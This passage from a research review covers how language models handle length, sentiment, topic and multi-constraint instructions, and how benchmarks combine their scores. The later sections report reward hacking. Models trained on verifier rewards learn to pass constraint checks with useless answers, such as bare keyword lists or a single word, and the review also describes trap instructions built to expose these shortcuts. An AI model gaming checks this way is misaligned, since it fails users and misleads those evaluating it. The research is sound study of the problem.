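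Scores for "at most" and "at least" were much higher, partly because half of the targets are easy. A model that never writes more than 1,200 words will always meet "at most 8,192", and almost any full answer meets "at least 16". GPT-4o averaged 97.0 on "at most" even though it could not control the length of long texts.

Nearly all models did worse in Chinese than in English, and most tended to write too much when the instructions were in Chinese. The program counts characters in Chinese and words in English, so the change of unit may explain part of the gap.

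Length is also harder to control when the input is long. Of the 26 models, 19 scored worst on summarization, where the source documents ran to 10,000 words or more. To separate the effect of input length from that of the task, Zhang and colleagues cut the same texts to different lengths and had models continue them. Scores fell for 21 models as the input grew. In a smaller test, Chen and colleagues attached CoDI-Eval's length requests to news articles for GPT-3.5-turbo to summarize, and its accuracy dropped from 55% to 29%.

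### Counting to ten

Models also failed at lengths of ten words or fewer. Sun and colleagues gave ChatGPT the beginning of a sentence from a romance novel or a Reddit story and asked it to finish the sentence with an exact number of additional words, from 2 to 10, and end with a given word. They used 100 sentences for each length.

| Model | Right count | Right last word | Both | Mean squared error |
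|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned for the task | 64% | 86% | 60% | 1.62 |
| ChatGPT, request only | 41% | 74% | 36% | 3.64 |
| ChatGPT, with three examples | 37% | 78% | 34% | 4.95 |

When given only the request, ChatGPT did much worse than a much smaller and older model trained on the task. ChatGPT's success rate was above 60% at five words but only about 40% at six, and its failed continuations were too short. Worked examples helped it get the last word right but not the word count, apparently because it copied the length of the examples.

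*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) tests Llama 3.1 70B on requests such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". For targets of up to 10 words, almost all the model's sentences had exactly the right length. Errors grew slowly beyond that, and the median error was still less than 4 words at a target of 24. The drop at six words is therefore not a general limit of language models, although this task is somewhat easier because the model can choose how the sentence begins.

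Newer models still often miss short exact word counts when the text also has to answer a question. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, about half of the answers missed the exact length even with the plainest wording, but the mean absolute error was only 0.71 words. So the wrong answers were off by about 1.4 words on average, which few readers would notice without counting.

### Why models miss

Chen and colleagues suggest that models struggle with length because they write in tokens while users count words. A long word may take three tokens and a short one only one, so a token count would not give the number of words. If this were the main problem, models should do better when the length is requested in tokens. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both units with three small models and targets from 100 to 400. On biographies, all three models had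 larger errors in tokens than in words. On summaries of government reports, Llama 3.1 8B missed token targets by an average of 109 tokens and word targets by only 33 words, while the two Qwen3 models did slightly better with tokens. The mismatch therefore can't be the whole explanation, although models may also do badly with tokens because users rarely ask for them.

Another explanation is that models misjudge how much they have written. Xiao and colleagues gave each model its own summaries and asked it to estimate their length. Both the estimates and the models' control of length got worse as the texts got longer. They could have worsened for separate reasons, but the comparison of units is more informative. Llama 3.1 8B estimated length more accurately in words than in tokens, and it also controlled length better in words.

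Zhang and colleagues found a similar link when they had models report a word count at the end of each response. The models with more accurate reports, including o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also had better Length Scores. The reported counts were closer to the requested length than the actual counts were, and GLM-4-9B-Chat repeated the number in the prompt even when its text was far from that length.

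Xie and Lee tested counting on its own by showing 11 models sentences of 1 to 10 words. Accuracy was at least 95% for sentences of one or two words and below 20% for sentences of ten. But they asked "How many tokens are in the sentence above?", so a model that reasonably counted its own tokens instead of words would have been marked wrong. Models can probably count words better than these results suggest.

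*LARFT* (2026) offers a more direct test of whether awareness of length matters, because it trains models to recognize length as well as produce it. This raised scores on length benchmarks by 20.6 points over the untrained models and by 4.6 points over the next-best method. The 4.6-point gain is a better indication of what recognition adds, since any training on length is likely to help.

A writer who has to stop at a particular word also needs to plan the ending. Dunefsky and colleagues looked for signs of this planning inside Llama 3.1 70B and found three attention heads that take the requested length from the prompt and whose combined output grows as the sentence approaches that length. Attention heads are parts of the network that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. To test whether the model uses this information about length, the researchers replaced its internal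 record of the requested length with one from a prompt that asked for a shorter sentence. The required last word then became likely at the shorter length.

Other work also finds information about length inside models. *How Much is Left?* (2026) uses a simple linear formula to predict the remaining length of a response from a model's internal activity. It avoids calling this a plan because the model may not use the estimate. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) changes the length of shortened sentences by adjusting the internal units that represent length. Models therefore represent length to some degree, but the representation probably becomes too imprecise to hit an exact number as texts grow.

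### Writing the count into the text

If poor counting is the problem, putting the count where the model can read it should help. Xie and Lee's prompt tells the model to write a falling number before every word:

```
<5>Our <4>train <3>leaves <2>at <1>nine. <0>
```

At each step, the model only has to subtract one from the last number and add a word. A program removes the numbers before anyone reads or scores the text.

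When GPT-4.1 wrote passages of 1 to 1,000 words on any topic, the countdown raised the share with exactly the requested length from 1.9% to 94.2%. The next table shows results for 175 requests that were more realistic and also set an exact length. Another model, o4-mini, rated quality on a 10-point scale.

| Model | Exact length, plain → countdown | Mean error in words | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
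| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% → 74.9% | 9.9 → 2.7 | 4.84 → 4.06 |
| GPT-4o | 7.4% → 63.4% | 11.0 → 1.6 | 5.24 → 5.22 |
| o4-mini | 46.9% → 80.6% | 2.8 → 28.5 | 4.63 → 4.69 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.3% → 40.6% | 23.0 → 463.6 | 3.65 → 3.98 |

(The paper's abstract gives GPT-4.1 more than 95% on these requests, but its results table gives 74.9%.)

The countdown raised both the pass rate and the average error for o4-mini and Qwen3-8B. Most of o4-mini's texts became exactly the right length, but it sometimes refused or stopped after a few numbers. Some of Qwen3-8B's texts must have run far past the target, because its average deviation was 193% and a text can't be more than 100% too short. Reporting only exact matches would hide the increase in average error for both models.

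The countdown also lowered the quality of GPT-4.1's writing somewhat. When the model first wrote an unconstrained draft and then rewrote it with the countdown in the same response, quality rose to 5.33, and 66.9% of responses had exactly the requested length. Counting down while writing seems to make it harder to produce good content, and drafting first separates the two tasks.

Xiao and colleagues have a program count the words. Generation pauses after each sentence while the program inserts the number of words so far. When Qwen3-8B summarized government reports this way, the share of summaries within 10 words of the target length rose from 6% to 48%, and judged quality hardly changed (4.95 and 4.93). On general questions, quality fell from 8.06 to 7.50, apparently because aiming for the target length sometimes made the answer worse. Fine-tuning on texts that contained the inserted counts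 brought quality back up to 8.07.

Feedback worked best when the prompt asked for a number of sentences. On the general questions, Llama 3.1 8B produced exactly the right number 33% of the time without feedback and 96% with it. For this task, a model needs only an accurate count after each sentence. To hit a word count, it must also write a last sentence of the right length, and it gets no feedback until that sentence is over. The difference suggests that miscounting causes most errors in sentence counts, while word counts also require planning within the sentence.

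### What newer models still get wrong

Current models handle short word ranges well. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), models wrote critiques of images, some with a limit such as 30 to 60 words. GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 31B met the limits every time, while three older models did so less than half the time. Without a limit, the models wrote three to seven times as much as people did, so the high compliance came from the instruction rather than from their usual length.

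Compliance is harder to judge when the limit is 1,000 words. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) found that responses stayed close to limits of 50 to 200 words, but with a 1,000-word limit they averaged only 881 words for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 280 for Grok 4. The paper calls this weaker compliance. However, a 280-word response passes under CoDI-Eval's rule for "at most". It fails only if the user wanted about 1,000 words.

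Models still have difficulty meeting exact length constraints. In *IFHierBench* (2026), seven models failed constraints on length in characters more often than any other type, and word counts were also among the five types failed most often. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash met the character constraint 68–90% of the time, and the other four models met it 24–32% of the time. The paper suggests that models have had less practice with character counts because IFEval checks word counts but not exact character counts.

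Reasoning before the answer can help, since the model can draft a text, count it and revise it. Zhang and colleagues saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet do this in its reasoning, with some success at 16 words but not at long targets. But in LIFEBENCH, which includes six pairs of related models with and without reasoning, the reasoning model scored higher in four pairs and lower in two. For example, DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model in its pair, averaged 47.7 on "equal to", while DeepSeek-V3 averaged 54.3. Differences in reasoning settings between tests may also matter. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned at high effort in *IFHierBench*, while Zhan and colleagues turned GPT-5.5's reasoning off for their test of short answers.

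At least some models have largely overcome their inability to write long texts. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, GPT-6 Astra typically wrote briefs of about 7,100 words without a word limit, six times the length at which GPT-4o seemed to stall. With a limit, it wrote about 2,300 words, and changing its reasoning effort made little difference. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote about 5,200 words with a limit, so newer models still differ greatly in how they respond to one. These results don't show whether GPT-6 Astra could write exactly 8,192 words on request.

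A model that can run code can count a draft's length exactly and revise it, so it has less need to estimate. The closest test of this is Xiao and colleagues' counter, which they tried only on models of at most 8 billion parameters. The larger of their two Qwen3 models generally gained more from the counter, which suggests that stronger models would also benefit. Xie and Lee had GPT-4.1 rewrite its answers for up to 15 rounds with all its earlier attempts in view, but it still reached the exact length only 67.4% of the time. Revising raised its quality score from 4.84 to 5.78 and took about eight extra calls per answer.

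## Several constraints in one instruction, and scores that combine them

On CoDI-Eval, GPT-4 produced the requested sentiment 91.6% of the time and the requested topic 93.5% of the time. If the two were independent, it would produce both in $0.916 \times 0.935 = 85.6\%$ of texts. When Chen and colleagues asked for both in one instruction, it produced both in 70.2% of texts. All 19 models they tested scored below the product of their two separate rates, by between 3 and 26 percentage points.

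| Model | Sentiment | Topic | Product | Both, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.6% | 93.5% | 85.6% | 70.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 88.0% | 95.1% | 83.7% | 76.1% |
| LLaMA2-70B-chat | 82.5% | 90.6% | 74.7% | 64.7% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 85.3% | 88.3% | 75.3% | 49.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B (base model) | 59.1% | 59.4% | 35.1% | 32.0% |

GPT-4's texts must have passed at least one of the two classifiers less often when the instruction named both labels. If the 8.4% of texts with the wrong sentiment and the 6.5% with the wrong topic never overlapped, 14.9% would fail and 85.1% would pass, which is the lowest joint rate those two scores allow. The measured rate is 15 points below that, so the way the failures overlap can't explain the shortfall.

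One possible cause is that some of the 162 pairs formed by nine sentiments and 18 topics are awkward. Joy goes easily with travel, but few people write about fitness with disgust. The two labels can also conflict, so that strengthening one weakens the other. In a disgusted account of a gym's showers, each sentence about mold makes the text more disgusted but less about fitness. Chen and colleagues suggest another cause, that a model may respond to only part of a complicated instruction.

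Classifier error can explain the shortfall only if the classifiers made more mistakes on the combined texts than their single-task error rates would produce, because the single-task scores already include the usual amount of error. They may have done so, since people agreed with them on 89.5% of the combined texts, and independent errors at the single-task rates would give about 93%. If every disagreement was a good text that the classifiers failed, correcting them all would raise GPT-3.5-turbo's score from 76.1% to 86.6%, more than its whole shortfall. It would raise GPT-4's score only to 80.7%, although this assumes that the classifiers judge GPT-4's texts as accurately as GPT-3.5-turbo's. Scores for each pair of labels would help show whether awkward pairings are to blame. If they are, the shortfall should nearly vanish for a natural pairing such as joy and travel.

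### From two constraints to 500

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested directly whether models meet each constraint independently of the others. She gave 15 models prompts with 1 to 12 constraints, drawn from 36 types that a program can check, and filtered out impossible combinations. With one constraint, the models succeeded 70.7% of the time. With eight, they met a given constraint 40.7% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time.

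Within a single model, failures were nearly independent. The average correlation between failing one constraint and failing another was 0.067, and the strongest correlations were between constraints that depend on the same feature, such as the number of sentences. But multiplying success rates averaged across models underestimates how often an answer meets every constraint. If eight constraints were independent and each was met 40.7% of the time, all eight would be met in only 0.08% of answers. The actual rate is about 75 times higher, largely because the average mixes strong models with weak ones. If one model met every constraint and another met none, the average would be 50% for each constraint and also 50% for all eight together.

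GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models, meeting every constraint less than half the time once there were seven. Twelve of the models fell below half at three or fewer. Many of the constraints are odd, such as making sentences steadily longer, so these limits probably don't apply to everyday requests. As constraints were added, success rates fell from their single-constraint level about twice as fast for constraints on structure as for constraints on words. Asking models to plan first didn't help, and taking the best of five attempts raised the limit by only one or two constraints.

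*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) added 1 to 10 compatible instructions to the same 216 writing tasks. Models followed every instruction in 57.4% of answers when given five and 21.3% when given ten. If each instruction had stayed equally easy to follow, the rate with ten would have been about $0.574^2 = 33\%$, so models probably also followed each one less reliably. A judge can also badly distort a combined score, as when GPT-4o passed 65.7% of the answers to ten instructions although only 21.3% followed them all.

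Kutomanov (2026) points out in *Instruction Capacity* that adding constraints usually changes the mix of constraints as well as the number. To avoid this, he makes every instruction a rule for replacing one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini could handle 37 or 38 such rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, and about half as many when the text had the highest density of words to replace.

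*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) used similarly uniform instructions in a realistic task. Models wrote a business report that had to include between 10 and 500 given keywords, taken from American companies' annual filings. The score was the share of keywords that appeared. The two best of the 20 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, stayed nearly perfect up to 150 keywords or more and then declined. GPT-4.1 declined steadily, and weaker models such as Llama 4 Scout dropped early and then leveled off at 7–15%. The highest score at 500 keywords was 68%. Newer models did far better in a 2026 rerun, described in Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, so these limits are already out of date.

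### Type and position

Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, built a modular test called MOSAIC to separate the effects of the type, number and position of constraints. Each of its 4,000 prompts combines a writing task (such as a marketing email), a product, and 1 to 20 constraints from a pool of 21. The researchers sampled the prompts so that each constraint appears about equally often in lists of every length, which keeps the average mix much the same as the lists grow.

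Whether a model met a constraint depended most on the type of constraint. Llama 3.3 70B organized the text into dashed lists 98.6% of the time when told to, compared with 66.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7.0% for a small DeepSeek-R1 model. All seven models kept sentences short more than 99% of the time, though the scoring may have helped, because the researchers counted any constraint that was at least half met as a pass. Some constraints conflicted. Models that included the required keywords tended to miss the target for easy reading, presumably because the keywords were long words.

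The effect of number was less regular. Compliance fluctuated between 7 and 15 constraints and fell for nearly all models above 15.

The results for position are harder to interpret. Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 followed early constraints more reliably, while Mixtral, Gemini and Claude did better on later ones. The score for position 1 averages over every prompt, but the score for position 20 comes only from prompts with 20 constraints. If long lists lower compliance at every position, late positions will score lower even when position has no effect. This could explain some of the advantage for early constraints, but it can't explain why three models did better on later ones.

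Vasileva shuffled the order of her constraints and found almost no correlation between position and success. Jaroslawicz and colleagues compared error rates in the first and last thirds of each keyword list and found them about equal in short lists. The bias towards early keywords peaked at 150 to 200 keywords, then shrank as models began to miss words throughout the list. With a dozen constraints, order probably matters little for most models.

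### One section or the whole document

The same constraint can apply to one section ("write the history section in German") or to the whole document ("write the document in German"). Goldstein and colleagues compared these two scopes in LIFT. Its sectioned tasks include an outline, and a checker tests each constraint only against its own section. The flat tasks have no outline, so every constraint applies to the whole response.

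| Model | Sectioned tasks | Flat tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

GPT-5 nano looks like an exception because the sectioned tasks have up to 80 constraints, while the flat tasks have at most 10. When Goldstein and colleagues compared only tasks with ten constraints or fewer, every model except Qwen3.8 did significantly worse on the flat tasks than on the sectioned ones.

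There are two plausible reasons why a wider scope is harder. First, the model has to maintain a property such as capital letters through every paragraph, table and list. Second, all the constraints apply to the same text, where they can conflict. The program that generates the tasks doesn't check different types of constraint against each other, so it could produce a task that requires both capitals throughout and a piece of working Python. In a sectioned task, those two constraints may apply to different sections.

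The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scope, though. Ten constraints spread over four sections leave two or three per section, while a flat task applies all ten to one text. The sectioned prompts also list constraints as bullet points, whereas the flat prompts run them together in prose.

Scoring explains little of the gap. Sectioned tasks award 10% of the score for reproducing the outline, which strong models nearly always do. But giving GPT-5.5 full marks for an outline on flat tasks would raise its score there only from 0.71 to 0.74. The judge is probably too lenient on flat tasks. In a separate check, it approved 292 of 305 items when it saw the whole response, although people had rejected 78 of them.

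Strong models follow a section's constraints almost as well as constraints are added to the rest of the document. With the number of constraints in the section held fixed, its score fell by 0.4% per step for Kimi K3 and 1.5% for GPT-5.5, but by 5.5% for GPT-5 nano.

### Constraints that arrive over several turns

Users also add constraints as a conversation goes on, and Xu and colleagues built ComplexIF to test this. The program-checked set has 1,245 tasks, each with one to three constraints from IFBench spread over 4 to 10 user messages. The other set has 1,471 tasks with an average of 6.8 written criteria, most of them checked by an LLM judge. Only the final reply is scored, and it has to satisfy everything the user has asked for. They kept a task only if a strong model had fully succeeded at least once in eight attempts, so a low score doesn't mean the tasks are impossible.

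Gemini 3.1 Pro led the program-checked set with complete success on 48.4% of tasks, compared with an average of 25.1% for the 14 models. On the written criteria, complete success ranged from 53.0% to 76.5%, and Claude Opus 4.6 came first. Part of that lead may come from the test's design, since these tasks were included only if Opus 4.6 could solve them, and it was also one of the three judges. The comparison between proprietary and open models is also uneven, because the proprietary models reasoned before answering and nearly all the open ones did not. Turning reasoning on raised Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6% on the program-checked set.

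On that set, 33.4% of replies to tasks with one constraint were complete successes, compared with 20.5% for two constraints and 12.5% for three. Success on individual constraints stayed between 33.4% and 40.1%. If constraints were met independently at those rates, at most 16% of replies would meet two constraints and 6% would meet three. Joint success was higher than that, the opposite of the CoDI-Eval result. Averaging over strong and weak models has this effect, as in Vasileva's data, and the filter had already removed combinations that clash.

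The number of turns made no detectable difference, and models met constraints from the opening message as often as more recent ones. The earlier replies in each conversation are fixed text by a strong model, which may have helped by showing how to comply. Longer conversations do seem to lower compliance. Kutomanov's review cites a 50-turn test in which compliance with even a single constraint fell by more than 11%.

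### How the combining rule changes the ranking

Suppose two models each answer the same number of requests, five, that each set a tone and a length. Model A meets both constraints in three replies and neither in the other two. Model B meets the tone constraint in all five replies but the length constraint in only two.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Length | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
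| All-or-nothing | **60%** | 40% |
| Share of constraints met | 60% | **70%** |
| Weighted total, length counting three times as much as tone | **60%** | 55% |

Model A scores higher under two of the rules, and Model B scores higher under the third. All-or-nothing scoring favors a model whose failures tend to occur in the same replies, because a reply with two failures scores the same as a reply with one.

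Real models can rank differently on the two scores. In Vasileva's study, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked third by complete success (39.4%) but eleventh by share of constraints met (42.1%). Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower rate of complete success (31.6%) but met a much larger share of constraints (55.6%). Gemini's failures may have been concentrated in the same replies because it put its answer inside the required tags less than half the time. Without the tags, the checker scored the whole reply, including any stray reasoning, which could break many constraints at once.

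All-or-nothing scoring suits cases where any fault makes a text unusable, such as an entry for a web form. Its scores depend heavily on the number of constraints per prompt, so they aren't comparable across benchmarks where that number differs. The share of constraints met is less sensitive to the number, but it counts trivial and vital constraints equally. A weighted total can correct that, but someone has to choose the weights. LIFT, for example, gives 10% to the outline and 90% to everything else. A score's name may not show which rule it uses. Purpura and colleagues report "prompt-level accuracy", which is IFEval's term for all-or-nothing scoring, but their formula computes the share of constraints met.

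CoDI-Eval takes the plain average of six task accuracies, which also gives some constraints and instructions more weight than others. Sentiment and topic count in their own tasks and again in the combined one. The 203 half-sentences in the toxicity task count as much as 1,000 instructions in any other task. The toxicity task's weight decides the order of two models. Qwen-72B-chat beat LLaMA2-70B-chat by 2 to 6 points on each of the other five tasks but lost on toxicity, 62.07% to 83.74%, so its average is lower, at 72.73% against 73.11%. Without the toxicity task, it would lead by almost 4 points.

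### Can a sentiment score and a length score be compared?

GPT-3.5-turbo scored 88% on sentiment and 55% on length, but the length test was stricter, so the gap doesn't show that soft constraints are easier than hard ones. A text passes for joy whether it is mildly or wildly joyful, which makes the request more like "at least 50 words" than "exactly 50 words". GPT-3.5-turbo scored 98% on "at least" requests. An exact word count is more comparable to an exact degree of happiness, which GPT-4 missed by almost two steps on a ten-step scale when Zhou and colleagues used ordinary adverbs. If a model had to produce the right sentiment 20 times in a row, as the toxicity task requires for harmless text, an 88% success rate would become a score of about 8%.

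Default rates may differ too. One way to allow for them is to ask how much of the available room a request gained. With $s$ as the score and $d$ as the default rate, that is

$$\frac{s-d}{1-d}$$

To take invented default rates, if a model wrote positive text 80% of the time unasked, a score of 88% would be 40% of the possible gain. If it hit a requested length only 5% of the time unasked, a score of 55% would be 53% of the possible gain, and length would rank above sentiment. The true default rate for sentiment is surely much lower than 80%, because CoDI-Eval spreads its sentiment requests over nine labels. Chen and colleagues did not measure the default rate for either task.

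Even taken at face value, the scores don't fit the slogan. GPT-4's lowest score on CoDI-Eval was 70.2%, for sentiment and topic together, compared with 73.8% for length and 86.2% for keywords. On MOSAIC, all seven models produced valid JSON at least 97% of the time, as checked by a program, but avoided unsupported superlatives only 66–79% of the time, as checked by an LLM judge.

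## Meeting the constraint without answering the request

A response can pass every constraint check and still be useless. One IFBench prompt asks for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, in a list with "!?!?" instead of bullet points. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) quotes one model's answer: "!?!? preludes !?!? caprichos !?!? romances !?!? ballads". The verifier passed this answer, although it defines none of the terms and an LLM judge gave it 1 out of 10.

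Tests of prompt continuation gave some protection against this, because researchers usually reported perplexity and sometimes asked people whether a continuation followed from its prompt. Both measures had flaws, but a bare list of terms would probably have done badly on either. IFEval, IFBench and the program-checked set in ComplexIF, from late 2026, score only the constraints. Xu and colleagues write that a model has to control form "while the response still serves the user's request", but a reply in the ComplexIF set can pass without serving the request.

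### Adding a task to CoDI-Eval

CoDI-Eval's main tasks contain almost no request beyond the constraint. The test prompt includes "generate whatever you want, no other requirements", so a model could satisfy an instruction to write 50 words by repeating "train" 50 times. Chen and colleagues deliberately left out other tasks to test controllable generation by itself.

The exception is their small summarization experiment, in which GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on length fell from 55% to 29%. The experiment used 100 instructions, 20 for each of the five types of length request, so the standard error is about 4.5 points and the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance.

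The model must have done much worse on some types of request when summarizing. If it had still met "at least" requests 98% of the time, as it did with free text, it would have met the other four types only about 12% of the time, down from 44%. But "at least" requests probably became harder too, because a model can't pad a summary as freely as a text on any subject. The experiment shows that a real task can make a constraint harder to meet, but not how the constraint affects the task, because Chen and colleagues scored only the length of the summaries.

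### Scoring the answer as well as the constraint

Yoon and colleagues scored IFBench responses both on meeting the constraints and on answering the request. Programs checked the constraints using the loose rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rated each response from 1 to 10 as an answer to the request, considering its helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity. The researchers also gave models the same requests without the constraints.

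Without constraints, every model in that comparison answered well. Adding constraints lowered every model's quality score, and the drop was largest for the models that met the most constraints. The paper shows each model's scores only as points on a plot, but it prints two responses by DeepSeek V4 Pro with their individual scores. Given the request alone, the model wrote a full explanation, which scored 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which scored 2.00. An explanation containing exactly five numbers would also have met the constraint.

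Bayes' rule, on which PPLM was built, also shows what the verifier leaves out. For a request $x$, a constraint $c$ and a response $y$,

$$p(y \mid x, c) \propto p(y \mid x)\, p(c \mid x, y)$$

A verifier assigns 1 or 0 to $p(c \mid x, y)$, the probability that the response meets the constraint. It doesn't measure $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of the response given the request alone. DeepSeek's five bare numbers and a full explanation with five numbers would both score 1, differing only in $p(y \mid x)$. In PPLM, GPT-2 supplied $p(y \mid x)$ as it generated the text.

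### When the verifier supplies the reward

The omission does more damage when developers use the verifier to train a model. Yoon and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning, using the share of constraints a response met as the reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without reasoning, and an intermediate version of Tülu 3 8B. The table gives averages over these five settings. CALIF is the researchers' own correction.

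| Training | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.98% | 4.51 |
| Verifier reward | 44.93% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64% | 4.59 |

Training with the verifier reward raised constraint satisfaction but lowered response quality in all five settings. This is reward hacking, which means earning a higher reward in ways that defeat its purpose. Without reasoning, Qwen3-1.7B's average response shrank from 485 tokens to 152. Its responses also became strange answers to the request. When the original model scored them without seeing the constraint, the typical probability of a token fell from about 22% to 0.3%. Across the five settings, satisfaction rose most and quality fell most for constraints on individual words, which had been hardest for the models before training.

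Pyatkin and colleagues had already found this trade-off in 2025. They gave one of their trained models a problem about a flower shop's profits, with instructions to use certain keywords, highlight some sections and write at least 972 words. It kept repeating the keywords in bold and never solved the problem. The model's score on AlpacaEval 2, in which an LLM judge compares answers to general questions, also fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

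*IFDECORATOR* measures how often models use such tricks, through trap instructions designed to elicit known shortcuts. For example, a model told to wrap a blog title in double angle brackets, like <<title>>, may return the literal text "<<title>>". Trained models used a known shortcut on 14.53% of the traps. The rate fell to 7.60% when the reward also required an LLM judge to confirm that the response fulfilled the instruction's purpose. Both figures exclude any shortcuts the researchers had not listed.

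### Putting the missing factor back

The obvious repair is to add a reward for responses that are likely given the request alone. Yoon and colleagues tried this, and the model learned to write long, repetitive text, which is easy to predict. CALIF therefore rewards likelihood only within limits. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the model answers each prompt once with the constraint and once without it.
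2. The original model computes the average log-probability per token of both answers, given the request alone. Call these $\ell_0$ for the answer with the constraint and $\ell_1$ for the answer without it. Usually $\ell_0$ is lower.
3. During training, the original model scores each new response in the same way. If the response's score is $\ell$ and it meets a share $v$ of its constraints, the reward is

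$$r = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ v + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } v > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \text{ or } v = 0 \end{cases}$$

A response that looks less like an answer than the model's earlier attempt gets no bonus. One that is more predictable than the model's natural answer gets nothing at all. The results for Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning show why both limits are necessary:

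| Reward | Satisfaction | Quality | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.22% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Verifier only | 41.44% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Verifier and unlimited likelihood | 36.78% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.00% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.67% | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78% | 4.01 | 550 |

CALIF protects quality but improves constraint satisfaction less than the verifier reward does. Over the five settings, it raised satisfaction by 7.66 points, compared with 17.95 for the verifier reward. But many of the verifier reward's extra passes were of little use. Where training turned a failed constraint into a pass, quality fell by an average of 2.05 points with the verifier reward and 0.28 with CALIF. Yoon and colleagues also ran three benchmarks that include content criteria. CALIF improved on the untrained models in 40 of 45 comparisons,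 while the verifier reward did so in only 14.

Other corrections have the same trade-off. Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer. This brought the AlpacaEval 2 score back up to 31.6, but the IFBench score dropped from 44.6% to 30%, not far above the 25.5% before training. Yoon and colleagues also tried giving the bonus to responses that an LLM judge rated highly. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3-4B with reasoning reached 41.00% satisfaction and a quality of 5.32, compared with 43.33% and 4.95 for CALIF. The judge version has a slight advantage on quality because it was trained with the same judging prompt that the evaluation used. CALIF's clearer advantage is that it needs no second model.

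### How much of the loss is avoidable

Some IFBench constraints rule out a good answer. One is "Only output this sentence here, ignore all other requests". Another requires the model to repeat the request with one word changed and not answer it. Pyatkin and colleagues checked their prompts by hand to avoid forcing a choice between the task and the constraint, but these constraints still force one. A model that obeys them scores higher on constraint satisfaction but lower on quality, which produces a negative correlation between the two scores without any reward hacking. When Xu and colleagues reused IFBench's constraints, they marked six as impossible to combine with any other constraint, because the response may contain nothing else.

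Constraints that ask the model to copy text instead of answering can explain only a small part of the drop in quality during training. They are three of the 58 types, or about 5% of the test if each type has about the same number of prompts. Even if quality on all of them fell from 4.5 to 1, the overall average would drop by less than 0.2, but the actual drop was 1.55.

A judge that isn't told about the constraint may also mark a response down for meeting it. For example, it may rate an essay poorly because every fifth word is in French. In the 2025 test, the judge received the request without the constraint, and Yoon and colleagues used the same judging prompt to rate how well responses answered the request.

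The best evidence against both explanations comes from prompts where the model met the constraint before and after training. The constraint and the judging method are the same both times, so neither can account for a change in quality. Quality on these prompts fell by 1.26 points with the verifier reward but rose by 0.01 with CALIF. In one case, the model had to explain code without repeating any word more than five times. Before training, it wrote a short explanation that passed and scored 7. After training with the verifier reward, it wrote only "config", which also passed but scored 1.

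This evidence concerns models with at most 8 billion parameters. Frontier models that meet more constraints also tend to give worse answers, but they differ in too many other ways to establish that verifier rewards are the cause. Three pairs of OLMo 3 models allow a closer comparison. In each pair, the version released after reinforcement learning met more constraints but gave worse answers than the version from before that stage. However, the stage also included training on other tasks, which could have contributed to the decline in quality.

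### The same loss outside IFBench

Quality can also drop sharply when the constraint is trivial. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave seven instruction-tuned models 40 questions, with and without bans on such things as commas or the word "the". The models obeyed most of the bans more than 90% of the time. LLM judges that compared the answers side by side rated the constrained ones 14–48% less comprehensive. Ten human raters who did not know which answers were constrained found similar losses for the three models they assessed.

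The table shows those three models. The first two columns of figures give the change in comprehensiveness for the instruction-tuned and base versions, as judged by GPT-4o. The last two come from a smaller test of ten questions and two bans, and give the length of the constrained answer as a share of the unconstrained one. For the last column, the model first answered freely and then rewrote its answer to obey the ban.

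| Model | Instruction-tuned | Base | Length, direct | Length, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −17% | −11% | 52% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −26% | −8% | 49% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −48% | +7% | 13% | 59% |

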